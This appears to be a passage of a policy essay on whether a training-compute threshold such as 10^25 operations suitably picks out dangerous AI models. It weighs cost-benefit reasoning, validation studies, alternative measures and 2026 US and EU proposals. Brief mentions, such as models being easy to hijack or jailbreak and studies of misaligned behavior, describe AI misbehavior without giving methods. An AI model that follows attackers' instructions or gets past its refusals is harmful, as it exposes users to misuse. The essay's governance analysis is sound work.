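The American state laws count more than a billion dollars in damage as a catastrophe. Suppose an examination costs $1 million and a missed dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected cost of a miss is then $10 million, so M is 10 and the two thresholds in the example are equally good. If the chance of damage is half a percent, the higher threshold is better, and if it is 2 percent, the lower one is. If it is 10 percent, the regulator should examine every model.

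Better data could narrow this range, but part of the disagreement is about values. Data can't determine how much money to spend to prevent a death, or whether a society should pay more to avoid a rare catastrophe than its average cost would suggest. Koessler and colleagues list three such choices in setting an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of precautions, and how to deal with uncertainty about both. Two governments with the same evidence could therefore reasonably choose different thresholds.

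In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority first announce an acceptable probability of failure and that engineers then test whether a system stays below it. Their method suits narrow systems such as automatic brakes better than general-purpose models, but the same division of labor would be useful for compute thresholds. They also point out that no major AI framework states in numbers how much risk is acceptable. Without such a figure, even perfect data could not show whether 10^25 is the right threshold.

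### Bell curves and changing relationships

Hooker argues more generally against fixed thresholds. She says they suit quantities that follow a bell curve and change little over time, such as birth weight. But a few models use vastly more training compute than the rest, and the amounts change every year. She is right to worry about change over time, but whether compute follows a bell curve is irrelevant.

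One of her own examples of a successful fixed threshold, the legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol, shows why. Most drivers have no alcohol in their blood, so the distribution has a spike at zero and a long tail, which is about as far from a bell curve as the distribution of compute is. The shape also depends on how the graph is drawn. Plotting the logarithm of compute shortens the long tail and can make the distribution look much more like a bell curve, but a threshold of 10^25 still separates the same models.

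The rule p > C/B does not depend on how many models are at each level of compute, but the regulator's workload does, so an agency with staff for only 30 examinations would need to know the distribution. The distribution also determines how many models are so close to the threshold that a small counting error could change their status.

The relationship between the measure and the harm has to stay stable. Birth weights have changed little over the decades, but hospitals have become much better at caring for small babies, so a given weight is less dangerous than it used to be. A threshold based on old death rates would select too many babies today. With compute, the relationship changes much faster and in the opposite direction, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

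A defensible threshold doesn't need a sudden jump in risk either. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where the highest tolerable risk of death to a member of the public is one in 10,000 per plant-year, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Neither number marks a sudden change in how a reactor behaves. If the risk from AI models rises smoothly with compute, it still passes C/B at some amount of compute, and the threshold can be set there.

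The exact number may not matter much. In the example, if M is 10, both thresholds give a total loss of 110, although one is ten times the other. So a government would have to show that 10^25 is within a range where moving the threshold would gain little, but not that 10^25 is better than 9 × 10^24.

### How doctors set the threshold for diabetes

Diabetes is another of Hooker's examples of a successful threshold. Blood sugar varies continuously, and no reading cleanly separates the healthy from the sick. In 1997 an expert committee convened by the American Diabetes Association lowered the diagnostic threshold for fasting blood sugar from 140 to 126 milligrams per deciliter. Its *Report of the Expert Committee on the Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus* explains the choice. The committee looked at how common a specific harm, damage to the retina, was at different blood sugar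 levels in three populations. It also compared the fasting test with a test taken two hours after a sugary drink. The old fasting threshold missed many people whom the second test identified, and lowering it brought the results of the two tests into closer agreement.

People still dispute the number. Wong and colleagues (2008), in *Relation Between Fasting Glucose and Retinopathy for Diagnosis of Diabetes*, studied three populations and found no consistent blood sugar level at which retinal damage begins. But both sides can argue from measured rates of a known harm. Doctors also usually repeat the test before diagnosing anyone, which reduces the effect of one bad reading. Hooker writes that thresholds like this one have stood the test of time. They have lasted partly because experts revised them when the evidence changed.

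### Seven conditions

A compute threshold would need similar support:

- a named harm and an agreed way to measure it
- a measured relationship between compute and that harm
- known error rates at the proposed threshold
- results that hold for later models
- an operation count that others can reproduce
- an advantage over rival measures
- a rule for revising the number

The lighter the duties that a threshold triggers, the rougher the answers can be.

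Governments have made a reasonable start on naming the harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) reviews the available tests for these harms and considers those for hacking quite mature and those for manipulation much less developed. Many safety tests also contain questions written by AI models, which can make the tests unreliable. Refusals are also unstable. Levy and Perl cite a finding that trivial changes in wording make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Even with good tests, each of the four harms might call for a different threshold, but the EU's law has one number for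 all of them.

Evidence on how dangerous skills vary with compute is scarce, and studies with few models can't establish much. *FUSE* (2026) ranked 12 models by their hazardous knowledge and by their defenses against harmful requests. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.56, but the 95 percent interval was 0.02 to 0.88, from almost no relationship to a very close one. A study of compute with only 12 models would probably be just as inconclusive.

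Nobody has measured the error rates of the existing thresholds, and regulators can't measure them by examining only the models above a threshold. In the example, a regulator who uses the higher threshold and examines 30 models finds 12 dangerous ones. If the threshold missed 8 others, its sensitivity is 60 percent, but if it missed 80, its sensitivity is 13 percent. The regulator's records look the same in both cases. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Testing a random sample of the models below the threshold would fix it with fairly little extra testing. A sample of 50 of the 170 unexamined models would include two or three dangerous ones on average in the first case and more than 20 in the second.

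Results from one group of models may not hold for the next. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behavior among 21 models, so the more capable ones seemed to behave better. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07, and for all 40 together it was −0.16. The study used test scores, not compute, but a relationship between compute and danger could fade in the same way. Anyone who proposes a threshold should therefore check it on models that came out after they chose it.

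A reproducible count of compute is the condition closest to being met, at least in the EU, where the Commission has published counting rules. Erben and colleagues report that the two usual methods of estimating compute generally differ by no more than a factor of two. The effect of this difference depends on how many models are near the threshold. If each tenfold range of compute contains 60 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, an error of up to a factor of two in either direction leaves the status of about 36 models in doubt. With the Commission's 30 percent tolerance, the number is about 16. Independent checks are still missing, and comparing the two estimates would not expose a developer who falsified both. Ansari considers three assumptions behind the EU's threshold problematic: that compute can be measured reliably, that the threshold separates higher from lower risk, and that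 it will remain useful as AI advances.

To compare compute with a rival measure, researchers should use each to select the same number of models for examination, then count the dangerous models in each selection. Nobody seems to have done this. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine the results of several general tests into an index, which they demonstrate with four tests and more than 30 models. They think the index may be more robust than an operation count, because test scores reflect the quality of the training data. That is plausible, but they did not check the index against dangerous outcomes, so its error rates, like those of compute, are unknown. The index also needs a threshold, which they leave to the authorities.

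The comparison should also include very crude measures, such as a model's release date or its developer's budget. If examining the newest model from each of the ten largest developers caught just as many dangerous models as a compute threshold, the threshold would add little. Compute would still have an advantage over tests because it can be known before training.

The last condition, a rule for revision, is only partly in place. The AI Act lets the Commission change its number, but Ansari notes that the law contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the range in which future thresholds will probably fall, so that developers can plan training runs that last two to six months. No law specifies which findings should lead to a change, but the rule p > C/B could guide that decision. If a government sets C/B at 5 percent, it should lower the threshold when more than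 5 percent of the models just below it turn out to be dangerous, and raise it when fewer than 5 percent of those just above it do. If both happen at once, compute is not sorting models properly in that range, and a different number would not help.

### A study that could test a threshold

Erben and colleagues say that experiments on the efficiency of the largest training runs are prohibitively expensive. Researchers could learn a lot for less money by testing existing models.

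Researchers might aim for about 100 models. These would include as many as possible of the models trained with more than 10^25 operations, of which Epoch AI has counted more than 30. The rest would be spread between 10^23 and 10^25, with extra models close to the threshold. The models should come from many developers and from at least two years, so that researchers can separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Developers could also supply copies saved partway through a training run, which show what more compute does when the method stays the same, but ten copies from one run provide much less evidence than ten separate models.

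Hacking is the best skill to start with, because its tests are the most mature. Each model would try to break into simulated company networks, using the same tools and the same two limits on inference-time compute. Developers would have to provide versions without safeguards. Before testing starts, the researchers would define what counts as dangerous, for example completing an intrusion that takes a human expert several days. The researchers could add biology later with fewer models, because trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help are slow and expensive.

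The study would also need confidential compute figures, and the EU is in the best position to get them. According to Erben and colleagues, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and hand over the figures on request, even for models below 10^25. The Commission's AI Office could therefore collect figures for models on both sides of the threshold. A separate body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could run the tests without seeing the compute figures. The AI Office would then match the two datasets by code number and publish only the error rates and the overall curve. Developers would still have to agree to provide the unprotected versions, and some would probably refuse. If those with the most worrying models refused most often, the results would understate the risk.

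The researchers would choose the best threshold using models released up to a certain date, publish it, and test it on models released the following year. They would do the same for the benchmark index, the release date and the developer's budget, allowing each measure the same number of examinations.

Even a study of this size would give fairly rough estimates. If 20 of the models were dangerous and the threshold caught 18 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 97 percent. Analyzing how far each model got, not only whether it passed or failed, would improve precision somewhat. The study might show whether 10^25 is a better threshold than 10^26, but probably not whether it is better than 2 × 10^25.

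The result would support 10^25 if the share of dangerous models rose past C/B close to that number, if the same happened among the next year's models, and if compute identified more dangerous models than the rival measures did. It would count against the threshold if dangerous models were about as common just below it as just above, or if the best threshold moved severalfold within a year. I think it is more likely that danger rises with compute but any threshold between, say, 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 works about equally well. In that case 10^25 would be a reasonable convention, like a speed limit, as long as the government kept checking it.

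### What experts think

Experts were far from agreeing on these questions in a late 2024 survey. For *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

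| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Scaling laws should inform compute thresholds | 0.31 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

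Participants agreed strongly that thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what would justify a particular number. They disagreed more about the statement that some thresholds should be based on compute than about any of the other 97 statements. They still moderately favored using compute as a first filter. Perhaps some doubted that compute thresholds are needed but thought that, if governments use them, a first filter is the best use.

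Participants from private companies rated the idea of the first filter −0.17 on average, while everyone else rated it 0.79. Companies would bear much of the cost of the examinations, so they may weigh false positives more heavily than others do. They may also know more about how well compute predicts what their models can do. The survey results don't show how much each explanation contributes, and only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector.

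Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. 26 wanted compute thresholds only in combination with other kinds of threshold, 3 thought compute was enough by itself, and 4 strongly opposed using it. Both samples are small, and the survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea. Between 12 and 14 percent of the experts answered "I don't know" to the statements on whether there should be one compute threshold or at least two, a higher share than for any other statement.

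## Other ways of sorting models and the 2026 dispute over the line

Nobody seems to have tested the alternatives to a compute threshold against dangerous outcomes either. But they err in different ways, so it is still worth comparing the dangerous models each would miss and the harmless ones it would select.

### Hooker's moving threshold

Hooker would replace the fixed number of operations with a relative cutoff. Each year, regulators would score models on an index that combines training compute with other measures, such as tests of ability, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The cutoff would rise as models improve, without any change to the law. A model trained with little compute could also fall in that group if its test results were alarming enough.

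The trouble is that the share stays the same no matter how many models are dangerous. If regulators examine a share f of all models and a share d is dangerous, even a perfect index finds at most a fraction f/d of the dangerous ones. Suppose again that 20 of 200 models are dangerous. The top 5 percent is 10 models, so regulators would miss at least half of the dangerous ones. If 100 were dangerous, they would miss at least 90, and if none were, they would still examine 10. Under the rule p × B > C, by contrast, a regulator might examine every model or none.

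A percentile makes more sense as a way to allocate limited staff. An agency that can examine 30 models a year should presumably pick the 30 that look riskiest. But then the percentage should depend on the number of examiners, so a fixed 5 percent has no better basis than a threshold of 10^25 operations.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a model. If developers release 1,000 models in a year, the top 5 percent is 50 models. If every fine-tuned variant counts and the total is 20,000, the top 5 percent is 1,000 models, many of them unremarkable. Developers would find it hard to plan because they can't know when they start a training run where the cutoff will be at the end of the year. Using the previous year's cutoff would solve that, but more than 5 percent of the new models would probably exceed it.

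The index itself needs weights. Suppose it combines three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Compute | Hacking test | Number of users | Index with equal weights | Index with 60% on hacking, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 58 |
| Model B | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 72 |

Model A looks more worrying than model B if all measures get equal weight, but less worrying if hacking gets extra weight. Researchers could choose the weights that best predict harm, but that requires the same data on dangerous models that compute thresholds lack. With such data, an index could fit past models at least as well as compute does, since it could give every measure except compute a weight of zero. It might still do worse on new models, because a few dozen dangerous examples are too few to estimate many weights reliably.

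Adding scores together also lets a low score cancel out a high one. A model that is excellent at designing pathogens and poor at everything else would get a middling total. Regulators could avoid this by examining any model that exceeds a limit on at least one measure, though this would cause more false alarms. If three independent measures each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models, the combined rule would flag 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent.

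### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger. Lawmakers already use such thresholds, but mostly as a second step that they leave to the companies. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require developers to put capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. A proposed California ballot measure would have gone further. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a new commission would set a capability threshold and have authority over companies above it that also met tests of scale, such as valuation or capital raised.

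If capability determines whom the law covers, that is settled too late for duties that apply during training, such as security. Somebody also has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, so a regulator who doesn't want to test every model needs an easier first filter, such as compute or a similar measure.

Test results can also understate ability. If the legal threshold were 40 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be above it with tools and below it without them, so its legal class would depend on whether the testers allowed tools. The law could fix the test conditions, but users could still give the model more time and better software than the test did. Regulators would also have to justify accepting a score of 39 percent but not 40, just as they have to justify a compute cutoff of 10^25 operations.

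Both kinds of threshold would miss some differences in risk, such as those that come from weak safeguards rather than differences in ability. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's 10^26 threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means making a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, and jailbreaking means getting past its refusals.

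### Comparison with the best current models

A definition can also compare a model with the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. A January 2026 paper on auditing frontier developers takes a similar approach. Such a definition never goes out of date, but it stops covering dangerous models as more advanced ones are released.

If downloadable models are six or seven months behind in hacking skills, some of them would match April's Mythos Preview around the end of the year. The leading models would be better by then, so a strict relative definition would exclude the downloadable ones even though anybody could copy them and remove their safeguards. A looser definition might cover models within a year of the best, but that margin would need the same kind of evidence as a compute threshold.

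### The size of the developer

The American state laws already use revenue to decide who has the heaviest duties. California's revenue threshold has a better documented history than its compute threshold. The Assembly committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's threshold then rose to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and neither reason has to do with danger. The same round of changes removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations to the legislature as a way to revise it.

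Company size is easy to check from accounts and shows who can afford to comply. It is also related to the number of users, which affects how much harm a model can do. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists a model's number of users and its uses among other possible ways to classify it, but a regulator can't observe either before release.

Another advantage of a threshold on research spending is that it includes experiments and failed runs, which a threshold on training compute leaves out. Anthropic would exceed any of the spending thresholds under discussion, however few operations it used to train each model. A revenue threshold works less well because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything.

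The main weakness of sorting by company size is that it takes no account of the model. A large developer's small translation model would have the same status as its flagship unless the law added a condition about the model. Dangerous models from small companies would not be covered, and these could include specialized biological models that cost little to train.

### The EU's presumption and exceptions

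The EU uses a compute threshold, but a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. No other law in force lets officials correct both kinds of error, which makes the EU's law the best answer so far to Hooker's objection to using compute alone.

The two corrections are unlikely to work equally well, because providers have good reason to request an exemption for a harmless model but strong reason not to report a dangerous one below the threshold. The Commission has to find those unreported models itself or rely on its scientific panel, and it can add only general-purpose ones.

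The ground for an exemption is also questionable. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Such a model could still be harmful. Exemptions create work for the Commission as well. One forecast puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. If providers requested exemptions for a third of them, the Commission would have 34 to 102 cases to decide.

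### Anthropic's proposal

The dispute over the American threshold began in June, when Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and let an independent evaluator review them. A government agency might also be able to stop them from releasing a model, and it would review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

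The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the duties are heavier. Anthropic writes that the scope reflects its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It adds that these requirements may fall over time, and that it might then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. McCandlish's December disclosure about efficient Claude models gave the company another argument for a lower threshold.

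In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. A company spokesperson confirmed this and said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, but their criticism was not about the number of operations. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

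### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the number. In mid-October he posted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

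Sacks has a point about the compute threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the price of 10^25 operations fell from about $7 million in 2024 to a little over $3 million by the end of 2026. Many start-ups can afford that, and more will each year.

But the framework covers a company that trains such a model only if it also has at least $1 billion in research spending or $500 million in AI revenue. A start-up that spends $3 million on a training run is far below the first figure, and few start-ups reach the second. If the draft bill keeps these conditions, most of the small developers Sacks worries about would be exempt. His objection is stronger for mid-sized companies. A software firm that earns $600 million from AI products and trains one modest model of its own would have the same duties as the leading laboratories. As training gets cheaper, nearly every company of that size that builds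 models will cross 10^25, so the compute threshold will exclude very few of them.

His comparison with 10^27 is weaker. It assumes that the leading models come from the largest training runs, and McCandlish's disclosure four days later cast doubt on that. If a leading model took, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^25 would be a fifth of that.

Both men have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic can pay for compliance more easily than smaller rivals can, although its proposal would put more of its own models under the rules. Sacks is a professional investor in the kind of company he wants to protect.

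### A definition kept by a federal body

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, define which models the rules cover. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. The Center argues that a fixed compute threshold makes developers of harmless models pay for audits and reports, and misses models that inherit their capabilities from larger ones through distillation or similar methods. Two models with identical capabilities can therefore end up under different rules.

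This diagnosis is fair, and a technical agency could revise a definition faster than a legislature could. But the Center doesn't specify which abilities to test, what score would be too high, or who would test models that nobody suspects. CAISI would have to decide all of this while facing the usual problems with capability tests. Its work on DeepSeek shows that it can test models below a compute threshold, at least when it has a reason to.

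### California's recommendations and the ASSURE Act

In November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends updates to the state's AI laws. Announcing the report, the Governor called for the state to set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement includes no compute threshold or minimum company size. Applying the standards to literally all AI companies would mean abandoning thresholds for the basic duties, which would heavily burden small firms and the state's inspectors.

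The bill that followed, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), is narrower. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would lower California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, and that it implements the report's recommendations and sometimes goes beyond them. Some duties would apply to every developer above the new threshold. The strongest, which include accepting evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company, would apply only to developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026) describes these developers as companies with the resources to meet those duties.

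Senator Scott Wiener, who defended 10^26 in 2024, now also wants to lower the threshold for coverage, as the Lost Coast Outpost reported.

Sacks's objection applies more to AB 1 than to Anthropic's framework, because a start-up that trained a model with just over 10^25 operations for $3 million would have some duties under the bill whatever its revenue. How much that matters depends on how light those duties are.

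### The drafts in Congress

The bipartisan Great American AI Act draft in the US House keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and adds company size. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a "frontier developer" would be a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. For a "large frontier developer", the revenue threshold would be $500 million. A company with no revenue would fall outside both categories, however powerful its model. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

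Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has a more elaborate scheme. The July text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which must mean 10^26, since ten times 26 is 260 operations. A large frontier developer must have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Because both conditions must be met, the bill again exempts a company that has spent billions but sold almost nothing, whereas Anthropic's framework would cover it on spending alone.

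The FRONTIER Act has the best rule for revising a threshold of any proposal in the dispute, but it allows thresholds only to be raised. An official in the Commerce Department would have to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, which is close to requiring high sensitivity and high specificity. The official would also have to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. Reviews would take place at least every two years. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every eight months, it could fall to an eighth of its earlier level between reviews, and the official could not lower the threshold in response.

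| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| State laws already enacted | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | Over $50 million in yearly revenue; over $500 million for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years for large developers; $5 billion and $10 billion for very large ones |
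| Anthropic | 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | 10^25 | Over $100 million in yearly frontier research spending for the strongest duties |

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states go beyond the federal rules and would treat AI systems that build their own successors as a catastrophic risk.

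### Arguments from coverage and cost

None of the parties has published evidence that models become dangerous at the threshold it prefers. Anthropic refers to its understanding of what dangerous models require, but the framework contains no test results or operation counts. Sacks bases his argument on how far the threshold is from the largest models and what it would cost small companies. That would be a good argument against 10^25 if models between 10^25 and 10^27 were harmless, but he offers no evidence that they are. The Center for Data Innovation shows that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, but not how many of them are dangerous. Bauer-Kahan's office justifies its spending threshold by what companies can afford.

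These considerations are legitimate, since a threshold should depend partly on the cost of examining a model. But they leave out the chance that a model just above 10^25 is dangerous and the harm that an examination would prevent.

Anthropic could supply some of this evidence. It knows how many operations it used to train each Claude model, and it tests its models for dangerous skills before release. Publishing the operation counts and test results for a dozen models would show whether any of those trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations had abilities that worried the company. It would not settle where the threshold should be for other developers, because their methods differ.
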